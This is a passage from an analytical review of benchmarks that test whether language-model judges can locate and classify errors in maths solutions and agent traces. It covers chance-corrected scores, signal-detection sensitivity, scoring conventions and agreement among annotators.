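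The last row also confirms that the location and category scores do not measure the same cases. On GAIA, the joint score of 0.616 is higher than the category F1 of 0.547, which would be impossible if both were accuracies over the same set of errors.

A judge could get part of its category score without understanding the trace. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of all errors in TRAIL, so these labels are often safe guesses. SWE-bench traces also contain more errors on average than GAIA traces (about eight versus five), which gives each predicted label more chances to match. This could help explain why GPT-5.4, reading whole traces, scored higher on categories for SWE-bench than for GAIA even though its location score fell sharply.

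Problems with the annotations also lower judges' scores. Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators marked the tool's span in two steps and the model's span in the next two, although the mistake was the same. A judge that consistently blamed the model would have got the category right every time but the location right only half the time. In another trace, the annotators gave one span two categories, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", for the same behaviour.

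Deshpande and colleagues also varied o3's reasoning effort. Raising it from low to high increased location accuracy on GAIA from 0.331 to 0.535, but category F1 only from 0.264 to 0.296. Both scores tended to be lower for longer inputs, and the rank correlation was stronger for location (−0.51) than for category (−0.23). Both findings suggest that much of the difficulty of locating an error in a trace comes from searching through it.

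### One critical step and one category

AgentRx offers a cleaner comparison because each run has one critical step and one category. Barke and colleagues collected 170 failed runs from four settings:

- Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services
- RelWork, a mixture of runs from two earlier collections, covering software development, mathematics, and web and file tasks
- Magentic-One
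- τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated retail customer

The annotators first marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical step. They classified it using nine categories, such as inventing information, misinterpreting a tool's output and making an invalid tool call. They agreed closely in a test on 30 runs.

GPT-5 then received each trace and the list of categories. In the main baseline, it returned the step and the category in a single response. Barke and colleagues also tried asking for one before the other. They repeated the test with o3 as the judge. The scores below are averages over three attempts.

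| Setting | Runs | Median steps | GPT-5 step (%) | GPT-5 category (%) | o3 step (%) | o3 category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| RelWork | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 46.7 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 34.1 | 43.2 |
| τ-bench | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 32.5 |

GPT-5 located errors much more accurately than it classified them in Flash, but this advantage was small in RelWork and absent in the two settings with long traces. From Flash to τ-bench, step accuracy fell by 50 points and category accuracy by 28. The pattern for o3 is similar. These scores are not adjusted for guessing, and the step containing the error is easy to guess in a three-step trace.

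Only the Flash gap is large enough to be meaningful on its own. One run in τ-bench is worth 2.6 points, so GPT-5's gap of 0.9 points there is less than one run. The 3-point gap in Magentic-One is just over one run, the 5.2-point gap in RelWork is between two and three, and the 21.5-point gap in Flash is about nine. The results therefore show that locating errors is no longer easier than classifying them in the long traces, but they do not establish that classifying them becomes easier.

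The number of steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. τ-bench traces have the least text of the four, averaging about 4,900 tokens compared with 6,400 for Flash, but they have 12 times as many steps as Flash traces. Flash steps are also unusually large, with about eight substeps each. If the judge had been required to name the substep, it would probably have located errors in the same traces much less accurately.

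Still, the four settings differ in more than length. For example, a third of the τ-bench failures belong to "under-specified user intent", meaning the agent lacked information it needed and either did not ask for it or went ahead without it. When GPT-5 also had a checklist of questions about each category, it labelled none of these failures correctly. Its overall category accuracy was 29.9%, almost the same as without the checklist. So the low category score in τ-bench may be due more to this one label than to the length of the traces.

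AgentRx also includes a method for helping the judge. A model writes checks for the run, such as whether the number of T-shirt options reported by the agent matches the tool's output, and the judge then sees a log of the checks that failed. With this log and the checklist, GPT-5 scored 39.3% for steps and 47.0% for categories on τ-bench, and 61.5% and 59.3% on RelWork. Its scores on Magentic-One improved less, to 35.6% and 42.4%, and those on Flash hardly changed. Even with this better evidence about the run, step accuracy remained higher than category accuracy on Flash and RelWork and lower on τ-bench and Magentic-One.

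### Failures without a clear location

Some runs fail even though no single step made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs and checked whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal after each change the agent had made to the database. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a change that made the goal impossible to achieve. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a human while success was still possible.

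A benchmark still needs a step label for these runs, so Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up. A judge could reasonably choose an earlier step, such as the one where the agent misunderstood the request. When they explained the convention to a judge based on Mistral-Small-24B, its step accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It had lost many of those points by defining the decisive step differently. Location labels can therefore depend on convention, as category labels often do in the mathematics tests.

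Accepting nearby steps raises the scores considerably. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents a method for finding critical steps in long runs, including household and software tasks. The method's answer was at the annotated step or up to three steps before it in 50.2% of cases, and within five steps in either direction in 72.8%. The wider window would often be good enough for a person debugging the agent. An automatic system that intervenes during the run would need the narrower one, because a warning after the critical step may come too late.

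### Naming the agent instead of the category

Some benchmarks have no error categories but require the judge to name the agent responsible for the failure. The judge usually has only a few agents to choose from, so the list of options is about as short as in classification. Who&When, the source of AgentRx's Magentic-One runs, contains 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems. It labels each run with the responsible agent and the step of the decisive mistake.

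Naagarajan and Streif report that the original step accuracies on the two parts of Who&When were 25.5% and 8.8%. Always naming the last step would score about 12% on the harder part, which is higher than the original method's 8.8%. The best later methods reach about 52% and 28%. The annotation can also be disputed. In one run, Who&When places the mistake at step 3, where an agent could not open some documents. Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where another agent tried to read a file that did not exist, because the system had recovered from the earlier problem.

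Barke and colleagues also applied a modified version of the Who&When method to their data. On τ-bench, it identified the responsible agent in 65.0% of the runs and the critical step in 18.8%. On Flash, it identified the agent in 16.1% and the step in 64.3%. The step may have been easier to identify than the agent on Flash because the traces have so few steps. The low agent score could also be specific to this method, since AgentRx identified the responsible agent in 82.5% of the same runs.

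LongRCA Bench is a larger comparison, with 1,140 runs from five sources covering software, travel planning, consumer services and web tasks. For each run, the judge names the responsible role (such as the agent in charge of hotels) and the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the system never repaired. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on all of the runs, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their own method, RCTA, selects suspicious steps and compares them with the instructions one agent gave another.

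| Method | Role (%) | Exact step (%) | Within five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 26.2 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Go through it step by step | 22.2 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| Repeatedly halve the trace | 23.0 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| ECHO (several analyses and a vote) | 27.5 | 13.2 | 24.7 |
| FALAT (tracing dependencies) | 19.0 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| RCTA | 51.1 | 24.1 | 37.4 |

All six methods named the role more accurately than the step. But always naming the most common role for each source, without using the trace, would score 40.3% on roles. Five of the methods scored below that, so their higher accuracy on roles than on steps is no evidence that they could tell which role was responsible. The sixth, RCTA, beat this baseline by about 11 points.

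Stronger models narrow neither gap much. On the 200-run sample, which draws equally on the five sources, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the role in 53.0% of runs and the step in 17.0% when it read the whole trace at once. With RCTA, it reached 64.5% for the role and 30.0% for the step. The role score was higher than the step score in all 30 combinations of model and method. People also had more trouble with the step. Pairs of annotators agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time.

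I don't think we can learn much about classifying errors from these results, because a role is closer to a rough location than to a kind of error. Knowing that the hotel agent was responsible usually narrows the search to its steps and the instructions it received, but doesn't reveal whether the agent misread a price or invented one. The comparison mainly shows that choosing from a short list of large parts is easier than choosing from a long list of small ones. This could still explain much of what happens in AgentRx, where the list of steps grows while the categories stay fixed.

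The effect of length is less regular within LongRCA Bench. All six methods were less accurate on the longer groups of runs than on the shortest group, but RCTA's step accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. Accuracy also did not consistently fall as errors occurred farther from the end of the run. The mix of tasks differs between groups, so these results, like those from AgentRx, cannot isolate the effect of length.

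### Labelling every step or finding the first error

The definition of "locating" an error can change the results as much as the length of the trace. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or incorrect or harmful (−1). They scored models on two measures. The first is the share of all steps that the model labels correctly. The second is the share of traces in which the model's first −1 is at the same step as the annotators' first −1. If the annotators gave no −1 in a trace, the model is correct if it also gives none.

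The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of the traces. Of the other 19 models, 18 also scored higher on labelling steps than on finding the first error. The exception was the weakest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B.

This is partly because later steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as errors, as in Hard2Verify, so a judge can miss the first error and still get most of the labels right. Fan and colleagues suggest that identifying the original mistake is harder than recognising that later steps are wrong. A single false alarm early in the trace also makes the judge wrong about the first error, but it makes only one of the labels wrong.

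The difference between the measures grows as the trace gets longer. The table gives Gemini's scores on the benchmark's four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Average steps | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error found (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 4 | 75.8 | 70.4 | 5.4 |
| GAIA | 7 | 79.7 | 65.2 | 14.5 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 10 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
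| τ²-bench (customer service) | 14 | 83.4 | 63.6 | 19.8 |

As the traces get longer, Gemini appears to get better at judging steps by one measure and worse at finding errors by the other. AgentProcessBench has no error categories, so its results cannot show whether classification would be easier than either task. But its two measures differ by 15.8 points overall, which is more than the gap between GPT-5's step and category accuracy in three of the four AgentRx settings. The choice between these measures could therefore make locating errors look easier or harder than classifying them.

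## How guessing, class imbalance and scoring rules affect the comparison

On the τ-bench part of AgentRx, GPT-5 scores 29.9% for the critical step and 30.8% for the category. A judge that answered at random would pick the right step in about one run in 36 and the right category in one in nine, so similar scores on the two tasks don't mean equal ability. Correcting for guessing mostly favours the view that errors are easier to locate than to classify, though how strongly depends on what counts as guessing.

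The corrected scores below, which none of the benchmark teams published, are new calculations from the teams' figures. The inputs are rough, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

### Correcting ErrorRadar's scores

The chance-corrected score follows from a simple picture of how a verifier answers. Suppose it knows the answer in a share $k$ of the cases and guesses in the rest, and its guesses succeed at a rate $b$. Its accuracy $a$ is then

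$$a = k + (1-k)\,b$$

Solving for $k$ gives the corrected score:

$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The last form is useful when two raw scores are close. If a verifier makes the same number of mistakes on both tasks, the task with the higher baseline gets the lower corrected score. GPT-4o scored 55.1% for steps and 53.1% for categories on ErrorRadar, so whether it was better at locating errors depends mostly on the baselines.

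Researchers choose $b$ in different ways. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a public ranking of language models that rescales each test so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) instead sets $b$ to the accuracy of the best constant answer, so that a model that ignores its input cannot score above 0. The two choices agree when all answers are equally common. On ErrorRadar, which has five categories, $b$ is 20% if it is based on random guessing and 38% if it is based on always choosing the most common category.

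A random guess at which step contains the error is correct with probability $1/n$ in a solution with $n$ steps. ErrorRadar's solutions average 7.6 steps, which gives a baseline of about 13%. The table applies these baselines to the human experts and several of the models that Yan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Step, against random (13%) | Category, against random (20%) | Category, against majority (38%) |
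|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| InternVL2, 76 billion | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| InternVL2, 26 billion | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o's raw lead of 2 points on steps becomes 0.07 or 0.24, depending on whether the category baseline is random guessing or the majority label. The last four models in the table all had higher raw scores on categories than on steps. Relative to random guessing, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 does better on steps, Qwen-VL-Max is tied, and LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL do better on categories. Relative to the majority baseline, all four do better on steps. This fits the weaker models' tendency to repeat a common label.

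The 13% baseline is slightly too low because it is 1 divided by the average solution length. The correct baseline is the average of $1/n$ over all solutions, where $n$ is the number of steps, and this is never smaller. ErrorRadar's solutions range from 3 to 20 steps, with an average of 7.6. The baseline would be highest, at 26%, if every solution had either 3 or 20 steps. GPT-4o's corrected step score would then fall to 0.40, just under its 0.41 for categories. A realistic mixture of lengths would change the score much less.

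Hugging Face had a similar problem with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its correction for guessing assumed ten options per question, but about 17% of the questions have between three and nine, as ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, avoids this by correcting each question separately and then averaging. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of options. If each step counted as an option, a wrong answer would lose 0.5 on a three-step solution but only about 0.05 on a twenty-step one.

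### Guessing from position

Comparing GPT-4o's 0.48 for steps with its 0.24 for categories is unfair to classification, because the category baseline always picks the most common category, while the step baseline guesses at random. An equivalent step baseline would always pick the same relative position, such as the last step or the one 80% of the way through. It would probably beat random guessing on ErrorRadar, where errors tend to come late.

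Yan and colleagues do not report how often the best positional rule would find the right step, but we can calculate the success rate that would lower each corrected step score to a given value. GPT-4o's score would drop to 0.24 if the rule found the right step in 41% of the solutions, and the human experts' score would drop to 0.37 if it did so in 52%.

Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step on 14 sets of cases from five benchmarks. On agent benchmarks, the best rule was on average 1.9 to 3.3 times as accurate as random guessing. On tests of written mathematics, it was only about 1.1 times as accurate. Random guessing gets 13% on ErrorRadar, so a ratio of 1.1 would give 14% and a ratio of 3.3 would give 43%. Errors in ErrorRadar seem to cluster more than in ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark they tested, so the true ratio is probably above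 1.1. But it would have to exceed 3 to erase GPT-4o's lead on steps, which seems unlikely for solutions of this length.

The result is more secure for EIC-Math, where the category baseline is only 11%. On the GSM8K half, GPT-4's type accuracy is 51.6%, or 0.46 when corrected for this baseline. Its step accuracy is 84.3%, which would fall to the same corrected score only if a positional rule could find 71% of the errors. On the harder MathQA half, the rule would have to find 51%.

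Naagarajan and Streif also propose a procedure for correcting step scores, which needs only the annotated steps and the length of each run:

1. Score the three positional rules and the random one on every run.
2. Choose the best positional rule on a random half of the runs and measure it on the other half, repeating this over many splits so that the choice does not inflate the baseline.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the method's, with a confidence interval and a test that compares the two on the same runs.
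4. Adjust for the number of methods and datasets tested.

They applied this correction to 30 pairs of methods and baselines, and the method stayed clearly ahead of the positional rule in only six. All six involved judges on ProcessBench. Several systems published by other teams beat the positional rules on agent traces, so the correction doesn't rule out real skill there.

The paper's main measure is the plain difference between a method's accuracy and the baseline, because the chance-corrected score becomes unstable when the baseline is near 1. In one set of retail runs, always naming the last step is right for 96% of the failures. A method that reads the model's internal activity got 12%, which would be a corrected score of about −21. With that baseline, raising accuracy from 94% to 98% would move the corrected score from −0.5 to 0.5.

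The 96% mostly reflects how Naagarajan and Streif label runs in which the agent gives up. When they kept only the failures whose decisive step they could verify by replaying the run, the accuracy of the positional rules fell almost to the level of random guessing. A high positional baseline may therefore reflect a labelling convention more than where agents go wrong.

### Correcting the scores on agent traces

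The AgentRx comparison changes more than the ErrorRadar one because the number of steps varies widely between settings. The table uses 1 divided by the median number of steps as the random baseline for steps, and 1/9 for categories. The majority baselines, all 33% or 34%, come from the category shares that Barke and colleagues report. The raw scores are for judges working without the additional checks that AgentRx generates.

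| Setting | GPT-5 step | GPT-5 category, random | GPT-5 category, majority | o3 step | o3 category, random | o3 category, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| RelWork | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Magentic-One | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| τ-bench | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

When both scores are corrected against random baselines, GPT-5 is better at locating errors than at classifying them in all four settings, including the two where its raw category score was higher. But o3 is slightly better at locating them in τ-bench, equally good at both tasks in RelWork, and better at classifying them in Flash and Magentic-One. The correction therefore gives only weak support to the claim that locating errors is easier.

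The category scores look poor against the majority baselines. On τ-bench, both judges would have scored higher by always answering "under-specified user intent". GPT-5's category accuracy on Magentic-One is barely above what it would get by always answering "misinterpretation of tool output". Relative to these baselines, the judges are better at locating errors than classifying them in all eight comparisons, but this again compares a blind guess about the step with a guess about the category that uses knowledge of which one is most common.

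A positional rule would have to name the correct step in 68% of Flash runs, 40% of RelWork runs, 31% of Magentic-One runs and 32% of τ-bench runs to cancel the lead of GPT-5's step scores over the majority-corrected category scores. For Magentic-One, the closest available figure is the 12% that Naagarajan and Streif found for always naming the last step in the hand-built part of Who&When. With that baseline, GPT-5's corrected step score would be 0.23, still well above the corrected category score of 0.02. The estimate is rough because Barke and colleagues sometimes chose a different step from the one Who&When marks.

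For τ-bench, the accuracy from guessing a step by its position could be anywhere from very low to high enough to reverse the order of step and category accuracy. Naagarajan and Streif's labels often mark where the agent gave up rather than the critical step, so the success of always guessing the last step on their runs is weak evidence of how well it would do on AgentRx.

Judges can also tend to name steps from a particular part of a run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, the judge found 8% of Magentic-One's decisive errors when they came in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A tendency to name late steps could produce this pattern, although late errors may also be easier to recognise. Because the decisive errors in those Magentic-One runs were concentrated near the beginning, a judge with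 this tendency would score poorly on them. It could score well on a benchmark whose errors come late without being any better at finding errors.

The samples are also small. Each AgentRx setting has 39 to 45 runs, so the corrected scores have standard errors of roughly 0.07 to 0.09. GPT-5's step scores exceed the random-corrected category scores by 0.17, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.06. The largest of these gaps is only about 1.3 times the standard error expected for a difference between two independent scores.

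The median is also an imperfect substitute for the full list of run lengths. Barke and colleagues report the shortest and longest runs in each setting, which puts an upper limit on the random baseline. Even at that limit, GPT-5's lead over the random-corrected category score would remain in Flash, RelWork and τ-bench, but it could disappear in Magentic-One, where runs vary from 5 to 130 steps.

### Sensitivity with different numbers of options

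Correcting for chance treats nine options and 36 almost the same, because the baselines of 11% and 3% are both small. Yet choosing correctly 30% of the time seems harder with 36 options than with nine. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people recognise faint signals, has a measure that accounts for the number of options.

Imagine that each option gives the verifier an impression of how likely it is to be the answer. For wrong options, these impressions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For the right option, they vary around a higher value, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), with the same spread. The verifier chooses the option with the strongest impression. With $M$ options, the probability that it chooses correctly is

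$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the corresponding cumulative distribution function. For each value $x$, the first factor is the probability density of the right option making an impression of strength $x$, and the second is the probability that all $M-1$ wrong options make a weaker one. The parameter $d'$ is the sensitivity. When it is 0, the right option is indistinguishable from the others and $P$ is $1/M$.

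Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, list the sensitivity for each combination of accuracy and number of options. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, offer an approximation that is easy to work out by hand:

$$d' \approx m_M + \sigma_M\, z(P)$$

The constants $m_M$ and $\sigma_M$ depend only on the number of options, and $z(P)$ is the point below which a share $P$ of the standard normal distribution lies. At 50% accuracy, $z$ is 0, so the sensitivity equals $m_M$, which is 0 for two options, 1.02 for five, 1.35 for eight and 2.05 for 32. The same accuracy therefore requires more sensitivity when there are more options.

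If we round ErrorRadar's average solution to eight steps, GPT-4o's step accuracy of 55.1% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.5. Its category accuracy of 53.1%, with five categories, corresponds to about 1.1. The human experts' sensitivities are about 2.0 for steps and 1.4 for categories.

GPT-5's scores on AgentRx give a more surprising result:

| Setting | Median steps | Raw step accuracy (%) | Step sensitivity | Raw category accuracy (%) | Category sensitivity |
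|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 3 | 80.2 | 1.7 | 58.7 | 1.7 |
| RelWork | 10 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 46.7 | 1.3 |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 1.0 |
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9 | 1.5 | 30.8 | 0.8 |

Under this model, locating errors gains an advantage over classifying them in long traces, whereas in the raw scores it appeared to lose one. Step sensitivity hardly changes from Flash to τ-bench, so the larger number of steps to choose from could explain nearly all of the 50-point fall in step accuracy. Category sensitivity falls by half, even though the list of categories stays the same. The two tasks tie on Flash, which had by far the largest raw gap in favour of locating.

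This depends heavily on the options being independent, which steps are not. In the notebook example, the wrong total in step 3 also makes the numbers in steps 4 and 5 look suspicious. Other steps, such as an agent greeting a customer, are hardly candidates. If only 12 of the 36 steps in a typical τ-bench run were serious candidates, GPT-5's step sensitivity there would be about 1.0 instead of 1.5, which is still above 0.8 but not by much.

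The formula also assumes that the verifier favours no particular answer, but many of the models on ErrorRadar strongly favoured "calculation error". The categories are not independent either. A judge may find it easy to rule out a system failure but hard to tell a bad plan from a failure to follow a good one. These sensitivities are therefore better as evidence that the number of options matters than as a measure of how much easier locating is.

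The chance-corrected score treats each answer as either known or a blind guess, while signal detection treats it as a choice between stronger and weaker impressions. Neither model is likely to be exactly right. Raul, McNally and colleagues (2023), in *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, combined the two to model how people identify letters hidden in visual noise. The observer picks the strongest impression if it passes a threshold and guesses otherwise. A verifier might do the same, identifying clear errors and otherwise defaulting to a common label or a late step.

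### Averaging over cases or over categories

ErrorRadar's category score has a further complication. Yan and colleagues say that they use macro-averaged scores as their overall measure of classification, but their headline figures match ordinary accuracy. GPT-4o classified 1,328 of the 2,500 errors correctly, which is exactly the reported 53.1%. Its accuracies on the five categories are 0.46 for visual perception, 0.50 for calculation, 0.64 for reasoning, 0.09 for knowledge and 0.46 for misinterpretation. The macro-average is

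$$\frac{0.46 + 0.50 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.46}{5} = 0.43$$

The difference is larger for models that rely on one label. The largest InternVL2 drops from 49.5% to 34%, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 47.8% to 26%. MiniCPM-LLaMA3-V2.5 drops from 38.0% to 22%, close to the 20% a model would get by always giving the same answer. The human experts drop only from 60.7% to 56%, so their lead over GPT-4o grows from about 8 points to 13.

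Ordinary accuracy suits a school that wants to know how often a tutoring system will label its students' mistakes correctly, provided the students make the same mix of mistakes as the benchmark contains. The macro-average better shows whether a model can recognise each kind of error, but on ErrorRadar it gives one knowledge error the same weight as eight reasoning errors.

Comparing GPT-4o's macro-averaged category score of 43% with its step accuracy of 55.1% would make the gap look like 12 points instead of 2. That comparison would also be unequal, because step accuracy still counts every case equally. A fairer comparison would also average step accuracy over the five categories, or over early, middle and late errors. EIC-Math avoids the problem by including equal numbers of each error type, so averaging over types gives the same result as averaging over cases.

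### Right category, wrong step

Joint accuracy is the step accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly located errors that the verifier also classifies correctly:

$$J = P(\text{step right}) \times P(\text{category right} \mid \text{step right})$$

Category accuracy includes a second term, for cases in which the verifier names the wrong step:

$$C = J + P(\text{step wrong}) \times P(\text{category right} \mid \text{step wrong})$$

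Credit from the second term is often undeserved, as when verifier B reported a nonexistent calculation error in step 5 of the notebook solution.

The published scores sometimes differ enough to set a lower limit on this undeserved credit. In one version of the AgentRx test, Barke and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the critical step first and then classify the error. On Magentic-One, it chose the right step in 23.5% of the runs and the right category in 38.6%. Even if it chose the right category every time it found the right step, it must have paired the right category with the wrong step in at least 15% of the runs, which is about two-fifths of its category score.

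A judge can also name the responsible agent without finding the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole traces from the hand-built part of Who&When. The step it chose belonged to the right agent in 59.77% of attempts but was the right step in only 6.90%. So when it identified the right agent, it also chose the right step at most 12% of the time.

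We could also use joint accuracy to check whether finding an error helps a model classify it. If GPT-4o's successes on the two ErrorRadar tasks were unrelated, its joint accuracy would be 0.551 × 0.531, or about 29%. A much higher figure would suggest that the model classifies errors better when it has found them. Joint accuracy is also much harder to raise by luck than either accuracy alone, because random guessing on both tasks would score less than 3%.

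A joint score also needs a clear denominator when a trace contains several errors, as most traces in TRAIL, the benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, do. Madvil and colleagues define TRAIL's joint accuracy as the share of the judge's predicted errors that match an annotated error in both location and category. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of annotated errors that the judge recovers. If a trace has eight errors and a judge reports two, both correctly, the first definition gives 100% and the second 25%.

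The two papers define location accuracy differently. A judge that reports very few errors has an advantage under Madvil and colleagues' definition, while one that flags every span in the trace gets full marks under the other. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* computes its category score across traces, so a named category counts as correct if an error of that type occurs anywhere in the trace. TRAIL scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the teams used the same scoring code.

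### When the reference label is wrong

All of these scores measure agreement with the annotators' answers, which may be wrong. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, a verifier that always finds the true answer will score only $1-e$. Step labels and category labels can have different error rates, so the two scores can differ even when neither task is harder.

Yan and colleagues give an example of an error whose category can be disputed. A problem asks for the perimeter of a rectangle and the student calculates the area. One annotator calls this a knowledge error, because the student may not know what a perimeter is. Another calls it a misinterpretation of the question, but the wrong step is the same under either label.

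Their procedure for settling such disputes may also lower the highest score a model could achieve. An expert may look at the student's notes or earlier responses to decide why the mistake happened, but the models receive only the problem, the two answers and the annotated steps. If the deciding evidence was in the notes, even an ideal verifier would have to guess. Yan and colleagues removed the cases that nobody could resolve, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves out some of the errors that are hardest to classify.

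We can allow for imperfect labels by replacing the perfect score in the chance correction with the highest achievable score, $c$:

$$\frac{a-b}{c-b}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an ideal verifier could match 95% of ErrorRadar's step labels and 85% of its category labels. Measured against random guessing, GPT-4o would then score 0.51 on both tasks, so it would no longer do better on steps than on categories. Measured against the majority baseline, its category score would be 0.32, well below its step score. Step labels also have limits, particularly for agents that simply give up.

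### What a fair benchmark would report

A benchmark team could supply most of the missing information without new model runs, because it already has the annotated step and category for each case and the model's two answers. It could publish how many cases the model got right on both, on the step only, on the category only and on neither. These four counts determine the step, category and joint accuracies.

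The model should give both answers in one response, so that the category clearly refers to the step it chose. Separate prompts could also help test whether answering one question interferes with answering the other.

The team could report two pairs of baselines alongside the raw scores. The first pairs a random step guess, calculated separately for each solution's length, with a random category guess. The second pairs the best rule for guessing a step from its position with always guessing the most common category, since both use knowledge of the common answers. The team should choose the positional rule and the most common category on one part of the data and score them on another.

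Macro-averages would show whether a high category score depends on one label. A sample labelled independently by several people could be used to estimate the highest achievable score for each task. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two corrected scores, the team could repeatedly resample whole solutions or traces and recalculate the difference each time. Keeping both answers together when resampling matters because a model's successes on the two tasks may be related, and treating them as independent could overstate or understate the uncertainty.

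## How well people agree on where an error is and what kind it is

A model can score poorly on categories because it misunderstands the errors, or because the labels are so loosely defined that another expert would have chosen a different one. Comparing several people's answers helps separate these explanations, and the evidence suggests that both are partly right. Experts often disagree about categories in ErrorRadar, and they agree much more when they can see the evidence for the cause. But models still do worse than people on cases that experts have checked for ambiguity.

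### When the cause is not on the page

Yan and colleagues also describe a dispute over a student who has to find the highest value in a bar chart and picks the wrong bar. One annotator calls this a visual perception error because the student misread the chart. Another calls it a reasoning error because the student failed to compare the values properly.

The annotators can agree on which step is wrong in both cases, because "The tallest bar is Tuesday" is wrong whatever led the student to write it. They disagree about what the student was thinking, and a written solution may contain no evidence of that.

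Yan and colleagues classify choosing the wrong bar as a visual error if the student misunderstood the chart, and as a reasoning error if the student read it correctly but compared the values badly. They classify calculating the area instead of the perimeter as a misinterpretation if the student's work shows an understanding of perimeter, and as a knowledge error if it reveals a gap in knowledge. To apply these rules, an annotator still has to determine what the student understood.

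Classifying an error is especially hard in ErrorRadar because many students gave the same wrong answer and may have reached it in different ways. For example, some students who calculated the area instead of the perimeter may have forgotten what a perimeter is, while others may have read the question too quickly. Once an annotator had written the faulty steps, a colleague could check the error's location against the text, but the category still depended on a guess about why the students had made the error.

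The definitions were also hard to apply. In a trial round, the annotators asked for a clearer boundary between reasoning and knowledge errors, and the team added examples and decision rules. The experts who later took the test still did worst on these two categories and matched the official label for only 35% of the knowledge errors.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement between two annotators can be misleading when one category is common. Suppose each labels 60% of errors as calculation errors and 10% as each of four other kinds. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree in 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this in the same way as the chance-corrected score, with the agreement expected by chance as the baseline. If the annotators agree in 70% of cases, their kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa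 of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Yan and colleagues describe how they settled disagreements but give no kappa, though we can estimate one from the human test. The experts' category score of 60.7% is the rate at which they agreed with the annotators. If both groups used the five categories in the same proportions, they would agree on 31% of cases by chance, and kappa would be about 0.43. The experts chose the same step as the annotators in 69.8% of cases. If errors were equally likely at every step, chance agreement would be about 13%, which gives a kappa of 0.65.

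Using the higher human scores in the MathAgent paper would raise these estimates to 0.60 for categories and 0.79 for steps. The true gap between steps and categories is probably a little smaller than in either pair of estimates, because errors cluster late in the solutions, which makes people more likely to agree on the step by chance.

It is also unclear whether the 60.7% describes the experts' individual answers or their final ones. Three experts worked independently, then resolved their differences through discussion, a majority vote or an outside adjudicator. If the figure describes the final answers, a single expert would probably have agreed with the annotators less often.

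### Removing the ambiguous cases

If ambiguous labels were the main reason for low category scores, models should classify errors very well once the ambiguous cases are removed. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The benchmark covers mathematics, the sciences, engineering, medicine and chart reading. Each case contains a picture, a question and a chain of reasoning with exactly one error, and the model must choose the type of error from four options.

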